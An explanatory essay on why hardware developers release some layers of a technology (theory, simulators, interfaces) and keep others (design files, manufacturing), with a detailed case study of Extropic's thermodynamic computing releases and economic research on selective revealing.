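# Partial open release in frontier hardware races: wider participation against proprietary advantage

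## What can be opened in a hardware technology, and what can be kept?

A frontier hardware race is a competition between firms or states to be first to build a useful new kind of machine, such as an AI chip or a quantum computer. Some competitors practice partial release, which means making some layers of a technology public while keeping others private. They publish the theory, a simulator or programming tools years before they have anything to sell, and keep the circuits and manufacturing methods to themselves. Extropic, a start-up that develops thermodynamic computing chips, has worked this way since 2024, and in March 2026 Google proved a result in quantum computing without showing the circuits behind it.

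A layer is one separable part of a hardware technology. Some layers can be open while others are closed, so neither word describes a whole machine well. One chip can have a published theory, a freely licensed simulator and a secret fabrication recipe. The same difficulty arises with AI systems. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) goes through an AI system component by component, and treats the licence and the documentation as separate attributes of each. A chip should likewise be described layer by layer, according to whether outsiders can see each layer and what they may do with it.

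### The layers, from theory to factory

Physical theory explains why a device should compute, including how electrical noise behaves in a circuit or how errors build up in a quantum processor. A rival who has the theory can check it, extend it and decide whether the field is worth funding, but still has no machine and no evidence that anyone can build one at a bearable cost. The *Frequently Asked Questions* on patents from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists scientific theories and mathematical methods among the things that many countries exclude from patenting. The developer therefore mostly chooses between publishing the theory and keeping it secret.

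A machine's architecture specifies how many processing units it has, how they share memory, and how data moves between them. Publishing it helps competitors partly by showing them mistakes to avoid. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025) describes Occamy, a chip from ETH Zurich in which the central switches connecting the processor cores took up 31% of the computing area. For its successor, the designers replaced the switches with a grid of small routers and fitted 33% more clusters of cores into the same chip area. A competitor who reads this can skip the first design, but still has to write the circuit's logic and test it. Testing often dominates the cost of this stage, according to *Open-source Hardware* (Gupta, Nowatzki and colleagues, 2016).

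A simulator is a program that imitates the new machine on an ordinary computer, and programming tools translate a user's instructions into operations the machine can perform. With both, outsiders can write algorithms for hardware that does not exist yet. A rival can do the same, and may then adapt the algorithms to its own chip. But the rival does not have access to the real device's behaviour. A simulator reproduces only the effects its makers thought to model, and it usually runs far more slowly than the hardware would.

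The next part that can be opened is the interface. For a processor, this is the instruction set, which lists the commands software can give the chip and the result each must produce. A competitor who has the list can build a different chip that runs the same programs. RISC-V is the best-known open instruction set, and both Occamy and a commercial processor, Sophon's SG2042, use it. The specification defines the result of an addition, for example, but leaves the design of the adding circuit to the chip's builder.

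Design files come in two main forms, register-transfer level (RTL) code and layout files. In front-end design, engineers write the RTL, text that describes how data moves through the chip at each tick of its clock. In back-end design, software turns that text into logic gates, places the gates and routes the wires between them. The result is a layout file, which a factory uses to make the masks that print the circuit onto silicon. A rival with the RTL can simulate the chip, change it, and load a small version onto an FPGA, a ready-made chip whose internal wiring the user can reconfigure. (FPGA versions are on average 35 times larger than dedicated chips, according to a figure Gupta and colleagues cite.) A rival with the layout is much closer to a product, but a layout follows the rules of one factory's process and is of limited use elsewhere.

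The last layer is manufacturing know-how. Most chip designers own no factory and send their layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The foundry describes its process to them in a process design kit, which contains geometric rules, electrical models and other data that a design must respect. A rival with the kit can design a chip that the foundry will accept. To build a competing factory, it would also need the recipes behind the kit, the equipment, the materials and people who had done it before.

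Foundries guard this layer more closely than designers guard theirs. The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) explains that many foundries will not hand over a kit until a customer commits to manufacture, partly because they fear leaks. Some older processes are exceptions. *Enabling Capabilities for Infrastructure and Workforce in Electronics and ASICs* (2022) describes how an initiative driven by Google led the American foundry SkyWater to open the kit for its 130-nanometre process, so that anyone can download it without signing a confidentiality agreement. Nanometre figures label generations of chip manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer and denser processes, and the most advanced chips now carry single-digit labels.

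### Four acts of disclosure, and one of secrecy

Developers who say that they have "opened" something may have done any of four quite different things.

Publishing a paper shares its ideas but gives readers no permission to copy the author's code or drawings. Copyright protects the wording of a paper and the text of a program, but not the ideas, procedures or mathematics in them, so readers may use a published method freely unless a patent covers it. A paper also does not have to contain enough detail for anyone to rebuild the device.

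An open-source licence grants permission to reuse a design. The usual test for hardware is the Open Source Hardware Association's *Definition*, which requires that anyone may study, modify, distribute, make and sell the design. The developer must also supply the files in the form engineers use to edit them. Deliberately obscured files do not count, and the licence may not exclude any field of use, including nuclear research. The definition leaves room for partial release, since it requires the developer to specify which portion of the design the licence covers. Material that everyone can read but not freely reuse is called "source available". Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, observe that some organisations use the word "open" as a marketing ploy without meeting the expectations that come with it.

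A patent makes a method public but still excludes others from using it. USPTO's *Enablement of Chemical/Biotechnical Applications* quotes the American statute, which requires the inventor to describe the invention in such "full, clear, concise, and exact terms" that a skilled person could make and use it. In return, an inventor who applies on time gets an exclusive right that generally lasts 20 years from filing, in the countries that grant it. A competitor can therefore learn the method from the patent but has no right to manufacture the invention, and in principle independent discovery is no defence. The competitor may look for a different route to the same result or wait until the term runs out.

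An open standard is a published specification that many firms can build to. It governs how their products connect. The chip company Tenstorrent, for example, has proposed an Open Chiplet Architecture, under which small chips from different makers would be interchangeable parts of one package. Each maker could keep the inside of its own chip secret. A standard can also depend on patented techniques, so firms may have to pay to implement it even though the specification is public.

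A firm usually tries to protect undisclosed information as a trade secret. According to WIPO, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and protection has no fixed term. The United States Code, in *§1839. Definitions* (2021), states that reverse engineering and independent derivation are not "improper means" of learning a secret, so a rival who works out the same method may use it, which a patent would prevent. Both firms can hold the secret at once if the rival keeps quiet, but protection ends for both if the rival publishes.

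Trade secret law can also protect knowledge of failures, because a competitor who learns which experiments failed saves the cost of repeating them. But employees who leave can take some knowledge with them. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for American juries, excludes the personal skills and abilities that an employee develops at work.

### Why theory travels faster than machines

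Someone who downloads the source code of an ordinary program can usually run it the same day, but someone who downloads a chip design still has to get the chip made. Paris and colleagues point out that large AI models are a partial exception among software, because few people have the resources to develop them. Gupta and colleagues distinguish fundamental differences between hardware and software from incidental ones. The fundamental differences are that a chip must be physically manufactured, which costs money, and that it requires a long chain of complicated tools. The incidental ones include the shortage of free design software, shared platforms and training. In 2016 they put the cost of licensing commercial tools and fabricating one prototype at about $1 million.

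The incidental part has since shrunk a good deal, at least for simple chips. Tiny Tapeout's *Wafer.space* reports that a new service charges $7,000 for 1,000 finished chips made on an old 180-nanometre process. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) says that fabrication for teaching is becoming shared infrastructure, which a university no longer has to arrange alone.

Even when designs and process kits are public, making chips still depends on someone buying factory space, as the closure of one company in 2025 showed. Tiny Tapeout combines many small designs from students and hobbyists onto one chip so that they can share the cost of manufacture. It relied on Efabless, a company that bought space on SkyWater's production runs and resold it cheaply. Efabless shut down early that year after a funding round fell through. The designs and the process kit remained public, but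 one batch never went into manufacture and another, already in the factory, was unlikely to come out. Tiny Tapeout (2025) estimated that it would have needed about 50 times its volume to match the old price without Efabless. It moved most of the stranded digital designs to a German foundry, which would only lend out the chips, and only within the European Union and Switzerland. Tiny Tapeout lacked a company willing to buy factory space for most of the year, but by November a successor to Efabless had taken in a run of 316 designs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *ttsky25b submitted* (2025).

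Money and a factory are still not enough without tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people learn by practice and find hard to put in writing. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described it by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Chip design requires a lot of it. Scheffler and colleagues mention the repeated tuning that Occamy's wiring needed, and they single out the high-speed circuits that connect a chip to its memory as work for experts. Reading that the tuning succeeded does not teach someone how to do it well. *Croc* (2026), which describes a course in chip design, argues that recent supply crises exposed a shortage of engineers with practical experience as well as of factory capacity.

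### A complete chip paper and no foundry

Occamy is a fair test of how far openness reaches because its developers have shared an unusually large amount. The chip has 432 computing cores, and the RTL of its logic is open source. Suppose a competent engineer has only the paper and the files.

She can study the design, change it, and run basic simulations of the logic with free software, but manufacturing it is harder. The ETH team produced its layout with a commercial tool from Synopsys, used ready-drawn logic cells from Arm and a memory interface from Rambus, and had GlobalFoundries make the chips in a 12-nanometre process. None of these is open. Open process kits stop at 55 nanometres, which is too coarse for a chip this complex, and Scheffler and colleagues say that only the advanced foundries can change that. If she asks a foundry for a modern kit, she may face what the NSF workshop report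 calls a chicken-and-egg problem, because she cannot get the kit without a funded manufacturing project and cannot plan the project without the kit.

She could go back to an older process. The same research group did this with Basilisk, a single-core chip made entirely with open tools and an open 130-nanometre design kit. Even a layout from open tools may need closed ones at the last step. *Lifetime-Aware Design for Item-Level Intelligence at the Extreme Edge* (2025) describes a flexible, non-silicon chip laid out with open tools, whose final checks before manufacture required commercial software and foundry-specific rule files.

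Publishing a chip design can harm the developer. Developers fear that large chip companies will read the paper, rather than the engineer in the example. Such a company already has the tools, foundry contracts and experienced staff, and the paper may supply the one thing it was missing. The need for a factory keeps out newcomers far more effectively than it does established rivals.

Even a rich competitor may find no foundry that can make a really new kind of machine. *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) argues that quantum design firms without their own factories will become realistic on a large scale only after the field has, among other things, a standard process kit. Until then, each laboratory has to build up much of the manufacturing knowledge itself, so a published theory helps a competitor less than it would in conventional chips.

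### What is at stake in the choice

Four terms describe what happens after a release. A spillover is a benefit that others, including rivals, gain from a developer's research without paying for it. A complement is a product or skill that makes another more valuable, as software does for a chip. Proof of feasibility is evidence that something can be done. It helps rivals even when the method stays secret, because they can invest knowing the goal is reachable. A technology is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a large quantum computer could model molecules for chemists and could also break encryption that is widely used today.

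The central trade-off is that the same release produces both complements and spillovers. A developer who publishes a simulator hopes that outsiders will write the programs and learn the skills its machine will need, but cannot stop a better-funded competitor from learning just as much. A developer who keeps the simulator private has to find uses for the machine without outside help, and may still lose its lead when someone else works out the method. Where the knowledge is dual-use, some of the harm from publishing falls on people who had no say in the decision. The size of these effects depends on which layer is released, who can build with it, and how close anyone is to a working machine.

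## What has Extropic released, and what has it kept?

Extropic builds chips that compute with the random electrical noise in transistors, which ordinary chips spend energy suppressing. *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool*, in Communications of the ACM, describes this approach, thermodynamic computing, as a promising way to cut the energy that computing wastes. The company has published its theory, the wiring plan of its main chip and most of its programming tools. Outside users will not get the chip itself before 2027.

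### How a noisy circuit computes

The basic component is a pbit, or probabilistic bit, a small circuit whose output voltage moves randomly between two levels that represent +1 and −1. A control voltage sets the share of time the circuit spends at each level, so a user can make it output +1 50% of the time, or 90%. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, measured such a circuit and found that its output takes roughly 100 nanoseconds to become largely independent of its earlier value.

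A single pbit only generates random numbers. Extropic builds a computer by linking many pbits, so that each one's odds of being +1 or −1 depend on the values of its neighbours. Linked pbits then fall into some patterns of values more often than others. An energy function assigns each pattern a number, and patterns with lower numbers turn up more often. To generate pictures, for example, engineers adjust the links until the low-energy patterns resemble the pictures in a training set. Then they let the pbits run and read off a pattern.

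The pbits do all this by repeating one step, the Gibbs update. It gives the probability that pbit i takes the value +1 at its next turn:

P(x_i = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β(h_i + Σ_j J_ij x_j)))

Here x_i is the value of pbit i, and x_j is the value of a neighbour j. The bias h_i is the pbit's own tendency towards +1. J_ij is the strength of the link between the two pbits, which pushes them to agree if it is positive and to differ if it is negative. Σ_j adds up the influence of all the neighbours. β sets how strongly the pbit responds. At β = 0 every pbit is a fair coin, and at a very large β it nearly always takes the value its bias and neighbours favour.

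Suppose β = 1 and the pbit has no bias (h = 0) and two neighbours, both at +1, with J = 0.5 for each link. The sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the probability that the pbit is +1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 0.88. That probability drops to 0.5 if one neighbour flips to −1, because the two influences cancel, and to about 0.12 if both flip.

A GPU, the kind of graphics chip that now runs most AI, can do this calculation. It adds up the neighbours, works out the 0.88, draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, and sets the pbit to +1 if the number is below 0.88. Repeating this many times for every pbit gives the same statistics as an ideal version of Extropic's machine. Outsiders can therefore write and test algorithms without knowing how the company makes the noise usable. The simulation does not reproduce the machine's speed or energy consumption, which depend on the circuit.

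Real pbits also deviate from the formula. *A Framework for Stochastic Differentiable Programming* (Verdon, Tyrpak and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Extropic's test chip, a pbit's actual probability is typically off by about five percentage points, even after calibration. A pbit set to 0.88 might run at 0.83 or 0.93. A simulation omits this error unless the user adds it.

### From a litepaper to open weights

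Extropic's first release was a short "litepaper", *Ushering in the Thermodynamic Future*, in March 2024. TechPowerUp's *Extropic Intends to Accelerate AI through Thermodynamic Computing* described it as the company's exit from stealth, and said Guillaume Verdon had founded the company in 2022. The litepaper explains the principle of thermodynamic computing using particles that float in a fluid and are attached to springs. Collisions jostle the particles, the springs determine where they spend most of their time, and making a spring stiffer changes how likely a particle is to be in each position.

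The litepaper's description of the hardware was soon out of date. The first chips were made of aluminium and worked only at temperatures low enough for it to superconduct, or carry current without resistance. Extropic planned to sell them to governments, banks and private clouds, and to sell a room-temperature transistor version to a larger market. But the design it presented in October 2025 used transistors throughout, so a competitor who followed the litepaper could have spent a year and a half working with the wrong material.

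Extropic's October 2025 release, which the company described in *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025), was much larger. It included the paper by Jelinčič and colleagues, as well as XTR-0, a desktop test platform built around a prototype chip called X0. It also included THRML, a software library that simulates linked pbits on a GPU, and the code for a replication that Extropic had paid for.

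The paper's main idea addresses a weakness of older pbit machines. An energy function that fits real data closely has deep valleys separated by high barriers, such as one valley for pictures of dogs and another for pictures of aeroplanes. Pbits move through this landscape in small local steps, so they can stay in one valley for a very long time. Jelinčič and colleagues instead use a chain of simpler energy functions, each of which removes some of the noise from a picture, and call the result a denoising thermodynamic model. Any maker of pbit hardware can use the idea, including firms whose pbits work quite differently.

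On 30 July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million. The letter is non-binding, and the money depends on final agreements and project milestones. The money would help pay for the first clusters of Z1, the company's first production-scale chip, and for Z1.5, a revised version from an American foundry.

That summer, Extropic released more software and the specifications of Z1 in *From One to One Billion* (2026). Torx is a framework for writing programs built from random elementary steps, such as flipping a bit with probability p. Thermalizers is a compiler that translates these programs for the chip. It replaces each step with a small energy function, holds the input pbits fixed, lets the others run and reads the output. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and shows that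 the errors of the steps add up, in the worst case in proportion to the length of the program. At the launch, Extropic had published this paper but not the compiler, which it promised to release within weeks.

Amico and colleagues also give Z1's wiring plan. The pbits sit on a square grid, and a fixed rule connects each one to 16 others nearby. One part of the rule connects a pbit to the one four columns across and one row up, and to the three others reached by rotating that step in quarter-turns. If the grid were colored like a chessboard, every connection would join a black square to a white one. The chip can therefore update all the black pbits at once, then all the white ones, and these two half-steps make one iteration.

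Extropic's latest release appears to be *Z1T* (2026), from 4 September. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, multiply large dense tables of numbers, and Z1's sparse wiring is poorly suited to that. Extropic trained sparser variants and ran the operations that Z1 cannot perform on an FPGA, the reconfigurable chip next to it on the board. It published the training recipe and the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of one of the larger runs. It also claims more than 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU, which is again an estimate.

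### The releases by layer

| Layer | Public | Withheld or still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The update rule, the denoising model and its training method | Nothing that a user of the simulator needs |
| Architecture | Z1's wiring rule, number of pbits and order of updates | The circuits that carry it out |
| Simulator and tools | THRML, Torx and the code for the 2025 experiments | The Thermalizers compiler, promised at the 2026 launch |
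| Interface | The settings a host computer sends to Z1 and the operations Z1 supports | Access to Z1 itself, planned for 2027 |
| Design files | Measurements of the pbit and block-level descriptions of the chips | Layouts and other editable circuit files, which neither launch announcement offers |
| Manufacturing | Reliance on mature transistor processes; successful tests of X0 variants from two factories | The foundries' process recipes, which are not Extropic's to give |
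| Trained models | Weights and training recipe for Z1T | The hardware they are meant for |

Extropic calls THRML and Torx open source, but the label covers only the software. Neither of the two launch announcements offers the editable design files that Z1 would need to qualify as open hardware under the Open Source Hardware Association's definition. In its funding announcement, Extropic calls its pbit designs "IP" (intellectual property), a term that covers both patents and trade secrets.

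A rival still learns a good deal about the circuit layer. Earlier pbit designs mostly relied on exotic magnetic parts that chip factories do not yet integrate well. Jelinčič and colleagues show that ordinary transistors, run below their normal switching voltage, produce usable noise. This proves to any competent analogue design team that the approach is feasible. Extropic has also shipped dozens of XTR-0 systems to early adopters, who could take one apart unless their contracts forbid it.

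### Why Extropic says it publishes early

Extropic says it released THRML so that algorithms would exist before the devices do. It wrote in 2025 that the library lets outside developers start on them while the chips are still not for sale. Extropic's *THRML*, the introduction to the library, calls it "a natural place to prototype today". Jelinčič and colleagues also say they want others to stress-test the design.

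Torx addresses a real need, since almost nobody has written software for a machine of this kind. Extropic says it created Torx because people did not know how to program the hardware it launched in 2025. The 2025 announcement also advertises jobs, research grants and partnerships, so recruitment is probably part of the motive.

Outsiders can simulate the hardware only up to a certain size, however. The largest model in the 2025 paper used about 50,000 simulated pbits. One Z1 has 269,568, and Extropic plans a cluster with a billion. One of its arguments for the federal money is that such clusters would let researchers explore algorithms too large to simulate on GPUs. The public tools therefore suit small experiments, and Extropic will control who can run large ones while it is the only owner of Z1 clusters.

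### What outsiders can check

Anyone with a GPU can rerun the 2025 experiments and check whether the denoising model makes pictures as good as the paper claims. Extropic says it paid an independent researcher to do this, but it seems likely that the funded replication is the code repository the paper links to. That repository has "replication" in its name, and the paper credits a co-author affiliated with Extropic for organizing the published code. If so, the replication makes the results easy to reproduce, but it is not a test by someone without a stake in them.

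The energy claim is harder to check, because a GPU that imitates a chip cannot measure what the chip would consume. Jelinčič and colleagues estimated that a machine of their design would use about 10,000 times less energy per picture than a GPU. The core of the estimate is a multiplication:

E = T × K × L² × E_cell

T is the number of denoising stages, K is the number of iterations per stage, L² is the number of pbits in a square grid, and E_cell is the energy needed to update one pbit. The usual values were 250 iterations per stage, a 70-by-70 grid, and about 2 femtojoules per update (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). One stage then uses about 2.5 billionths of a joule, and an eight-stage model uses about 20 billionths of a joule per picture.

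Most of the uncertainty is in E_cell, which has four parts. The figure for generating the random bit comes from simulations of Extropic's circuit using the foundry's transistor models. The figure for setting the bias comes from a physical model of a possible circuit, and those for the clock and for communication between pbits come from physical reasoning. Jelinčič and colleagues present the total as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Their GPU figure understates the GPU's energy use, because they divided the number of arithmetic operations by the manufacturer's efficiency rating, and GPUs are less efficient in practice.

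The benchmark was also very small. It used Fashion-MNIST, a set of thumbnail pictures of clothing, with every pixel reduced to black or white. Extropic said plainly in 2025 that the 10,000-fold figure came from simulations on small benchmarks. In 2026 it wrote that for the right workloads its compiler "can deliver up to 10,000x greater energy efficiency than GPUs", without mentioning the simulations in that sentence. The evidence had not become stronger since 2025, because Amico and colleagues ran all their demonstrations of the compiler in software.

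In their paper, they also estimate that reading out Z1's state uses as much energy as 100 to 1,000 iterations, and that loading new links takes considerably more. A program that reads the chip after every 250 iterations would use between 0.4 and 4 times as much energy on reading as on computing. The advantage over a GPU is therefore largest for programs that run many iterations between reads and rarely load new links.

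Verdon and colleagues report one experiment on real hardware. They used random bits from X0 to sample a ring of eight linked variables. The ring has only 256 possible patterns, so they could calculate the right answer exactly. With 20,000 samples, the chip's randomness did about as well as a software random-number generator. But the pbits on X0 are not wired together, and a host computer and an FPGA handled all the links. The experiment supports the claim that the noise is good enough, but it does not test linked pbits in silicon, which Z1 adds.

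Readers can at least compare Extropic's figures for Z1 with one another. Amico and colleagues estimate that the whole chip uses 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per iteration, or about 1.2 femtojoules per pbit, which is close to the 2025 estimate. They expect between 1 and 10 million iterations a second, while Extropic advertises a sampling rate above 50 million, though the two numbers may count different events, such as draws by one pbit and passes over the whole chip. The launch page also lists 215,904 coupling parameters, but 269,568 pbits with 16 neighbours each would have about 2.2 million links. Extropic could clear up both discrepancies with a data sheet.

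### Outside views, and a rival's approach

There has been little independent assessment so far. The 2025 paper has been published in the journal *npj Unconventional Computing*. The Quantum Insider gives a careful account of it in *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, which stresses that only the random-number circuit physically exists and that nobody has yet worked out how to scale the method to complex data. Jelinčič and colleagues acknowledge this too. In their experiments, adding pbits without also adding connections could make the pictures worse.

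*AI inference needs new hardware*, from Extropic's competitor Normal Computing, argues that probabilistic bits force users to train new models, whereas hardware that matters this decade must run the models and tools people already have. Normal has an interest in saying so, but Extropic's own work supports the first point, since Z1T consists of models trained specially to suit Z1. Extropic's claimed advantage also fell from 10,000-fold to 100-fold when the company moved from small images of clothing to something closer to commercial AI. The two estimates rest on different set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but the smaller one is the better guide to what a data centre might hope for.

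Normal Computing also makes thermodynamic chips. Its first, CN101, solves large systems of linear equations and draws random samples. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, presents CN101 as a way to exploit principles found in natural systems. Published theory in this field can include almost no detail about circuits. *Thermodynamic AI and the fluctuation frontier* (2023), for example, describes its hardware only in the abstract, because either analogue electronics or optics could implement it. In its chip announcement, Normal lists CN101's uses and a schedule for two successors up to early 2028, and calls its sampling method "proprietary", though a company can own a method and still publish a description of it.

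Extropic has a much stronger reason than Normal to release a simulator and a wiring plan before it has a Z1 to sell, because its chips are of little use without new algorithms. Normal intends its chips to run customers' existing models, and if they can, it has little need for outsiders to invent algorithms.

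## Why would a developer give away theory before it has a product?

Many innovators let their knowledge spill over to rivals, although economists long assumed they would avoid this wherever they could, even at some cost. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003) set out to explain why in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*. They define free revealing as giving up all intellectual property rights in a piece of information and letting every interested party have it without payment. In selective revealing, a firm gives away only chosen knowledge to change what others do, and protects the rest.

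*Cui Bono?*, by Oliver Alexy, Gerard George and Ammon Salter (2013), explains when publishing may work better than a contract. A contract requires a known partner who is willing to sign. A firm that doesn't know who could help it, or lacks the resources to coordinate all its potential partners, can publish and see who responds. The developer of a new kind of computer is in this position, because the first person to find a good use for the machine may be a student the developer has never heard of.

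Secrecy may also be worth less than it seems. Edwin Mansfield studied 100 American firms in 1985 and found that rivals generally learned of a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and of the details of a new product or process within about a year. Von Hippel (2005), in *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations*, concludes that the practical choice is often between revealing an idea now and having it leak a little later. This is more convincing for theory than for manufacturing, because an engineer who changes jobs can take an equation with her, but not a factory's recipes and the tacit knowledge of everyone who worked there. A firm that expects its theory to leak therefore loses little by publishing it, and still has good reason to guard the other layers.

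### Iron furnaces and pumping engines

In 1983, the economic historian Robert Allen became the first to describe routine disclosure among competing firms, which he called collective invention. He studied iron makers in England's Cleveland district between 1850 and 1875, who saved energy by building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them. Employees of rival firms reported their designs and results at professional meetings and in print. Allen offered three explanations, which Harhoff and colleagues summarise. The reputation a firm or its managers gained might make up for some lost profit. Secrecy would have been expensive because contractors built the furnaces and consulting engineers moved from firm to firm. Disclosure might even raise profits, if the design suited the inventor's plant better than rivals' plants or enlarged the market for everyone.

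Mine engineers in Cornwall did much the same. Von Hippel, drawing on research by Alessandro Nuvolari, describes how Richard Trevithick developed a high-pressure steam engine in 1812 and let everyone use the design without charge. Other engineers published their improvements to it in a monthly journal that a group of mine managers had founded to spread good practice.

But the Cornish mines sold copper and tin, not engines, so a better pump at the next mine probably lost them few customers. A chip start-up sells the machine. The furnaces and engines were also already running, so readers could copy something that worked. These differences make the early release of chip theory harder to justify than anything Allen described. To justify it, a developer with no product needs outsiders to add something it can't supply itself.

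### Outsiders who write the missing algorithms

Harhoff and colleagues built a model of when outside help is worth its price. Two competing firms use the same kind of equipment, and one of them invents an improvement worth δ to it if it keeps the idea secret. If it reveals the idea, a manufacturer may refine it and sell the result to both firms. The refined version is worth (1 + μ)δ to the inventor, but only a fraction γ of that to the rival, because the inventor designed it around its own needs. Each firm pays c to adopt it. Competition costs the inventor a fraction α of whatever benefit the rival gets. If the rival adopts, revealing pays when

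(1 + μ)δ × (1 − αγ) − c > δ

Suppose the secret improvement is worth $1 million to the inventor, the manufacturer doubles that to $2 million, adoption costs $250,000, and the rival gains half as much as the inventor, or $1 million. If α, the share of the rival's gain that the inventor loses, is 0.5, the inventor ends up with $2 million − $0.5 million − $0.25 million, or $1.25 million, and should reveal the improvement. If α is 1, the inventor ends up with $0.75 million and should keep it secret. An idea can also be too specialised to be worth revealing. The manufacturer in the model refines an idea only if both firms will buy the result, so it won't refine one that is nearly useless to the rival.

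For a new computer, outside programmers take the place of the manufacturer. The developer wants them to contribute a lot, and it wants their algorithms to run better on its chip than on rival chips. Extropic is betting that its free tools will lead to both. The bet fails if outsiders can't do the important work without hardware they don't have, or if their algorithms run just as well on a rival's machine.

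Some figures on what firms expect from outsiders come from embedded Linux, the versions of the free Linux operating system that run inside devices such as mobile phones and machine controls. For *Munich/MIT Survey*, Henkel and Tins (2004) posted a questionnaire on websites and mailing lists from November 2003 to March 2004 and received 268 valid responses, nearly three quarters of them from people at firms. Software companies reported revealing an average of 57.5% of the code that others could use. Makers of devices and components averaged 45.5%, though half of them revealed less than about a third. *Patterns of Free Revealing* (Henkel, 2004) puts the overall average at 49%.

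The survey also asked why firms revealed code. These are the shares of respondents who agreed with some of the reasons:

| Reason for revealing code | Software companies | Device and component makers |
|---|---|---|
| The licence requires it | 66% | 65% |
| Other developers fix bugs and share the fixes | 63% | 60% |
| Others develop the code further and share the results | 60% | 58% |
| Good code improves the company's technical reputation | 60% | 45% |
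| The firm's own version should quickly become the standard | 38% | 30% |
| The firm spots potential employees by their suggestions | 20% | 12% |

Technical help ranks well above standards and hiring, which supports the case for releasing tools early. But the respondents selected themselves, and only 125 people answered the question about their firm's share of revealed code. The top row is a bigger problem, because Linux's licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to give recipients the source code. Henkel's *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006) describes the firms as contributing code without any obligation. But in *The emergence of openness*, Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy (2014) write that most respondents to that survey were legally required to disclose and could choose only when. The survey is therefore better evidence of what firms like about openness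 than of how often they would choose it.

Many of the firms also worried about competitors, and 38% of the hardware makers called the loss of competitive advantage a "very important" reason for keeping code secret. Some released code only after a delay, or only once a device was on sale and buyers asked for it. The survey barely covers developers that publish years before their first sale.

### A free complement, and an interface people already know

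A chip company can afford to give software away if the software makes people buy the chip. David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) explains when this is likely to go wrong. An invention usually needs complementary assets to make money, such as factories, distribution, customer service and related products. If the invention is easy to copy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns those assets, who may not be the inventor. EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s but lost the market to firms like General Electric that were better at selling to and supporting hospitals.

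Giving away theory is safest for a firm that owns something scarce that others need to apply it, such as a finished chip that nobody else can make. Before that chip exists, established chipmakers are more likely than the theory's author to own such an asset.

Henkel and colleagues (2014) studied a purer case of a free complement. Makers of processors, circuit boards and data-acquisition cards have to supply a driver, the program through which an operating system controls the component. A driver is useless without its component, but its source code reveals part of the product's design. Firms could legally keep Linux drivers secret, and many did until customers asked for the code so that they could adapt the driver and fix faults themselves. The firms then found that publishing the code also brought them help with testing and a better reputation. In 2006, 24 of 67 firms published all their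 driver code, 22 published some and 21 published none. 80% of survey respondents agreed that available source code was a valuable marketing argument.

This is stronger evidence than the earlier survey because the choice was voluntary. It comes from companies whose paying customers were asking for something specific. Henkel and colleagues add that openness particularly suited firms whose technology was not at the leading edge, since they had less advantage to lose. They cite press reports that Intel, competing in graphics with ATI and NVIDIA, tried to win customers with open drivers rather than superior chips.

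Free tools may also make a firm's interface the standard, because people who have written programs for one machine will want later machines to run them. Von Hippel points out that a freely revealed design can become an informal standard and pre-empt competing versions. If the design also suits the inventor's own equipment best, the advantage can be permanent. Firms therefore have a reason to reveal their designs before their competitors do.

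IBM's experience with copper wiring is the closest precedent in chips. IBM was the first to develop a process for connecting the elements of a chip with copper instead of aluminium. To use it on a production scale, IBM needed new equipment, which suppliers would develop only if they could sell it to the whole industry. So, after a delay, IBM began to share more and more of the process with suppliers and rival chipmakers to make its approach the standard. Harhoff and colleagues quote Kwanghui Lim, who studied the episode and thought sharing became feasible only after IBM had established itself as the leader. Otherwise, another firm might have used the knowledge to reach the market first.

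A start-up without a product has no such lead to protect it. Its interface becomes a standard only if many programmers adopt it before a rival releases its own. Even then, a competitor legally free to implement the same interface can sell those programmers a better machine.

### Recruits and investors

Start-ups in a new field need people with skills that hardly any university teaches. Published tools let candidates teach themselves, and good papers give them a reason to apply. The embedded Linux figures for hiring are low, but firms were asked only whether they identified potential employees by looking at suggestions on their code, so the figures leave out anyone who applied because the work looked interesting.

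Publication also advertises a firm's staff to other employers, which may well be competitors. About 40% of the programmers at firms told Henkel and Tins that they revealed code to show their skills to future employers. Openness helps with recruitment only if the firm can keep the people it attracts, and a large rival can usually pay more.

Investors can't judge research that a firm keeps secret. In *Innovation and Communication* (1983), Sudipto Bhattacharya and Jay Ritter model a firm that needs outside money to compete for an invention. The firm knows how good its research is, but investors don't, and they won't take its word for it. The firm can prove its quality by disclosing technical knowledge, but rivals also read the disclosure, which improves their chances of getting the invention first.

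The firm does best by disclosing part of what it knows. Investors can then infer how much it is still holding back, because a weaker firm would lose too much of its advantage by making the same disclosure. The firm accepts stronger competition in return for cheaper capital.

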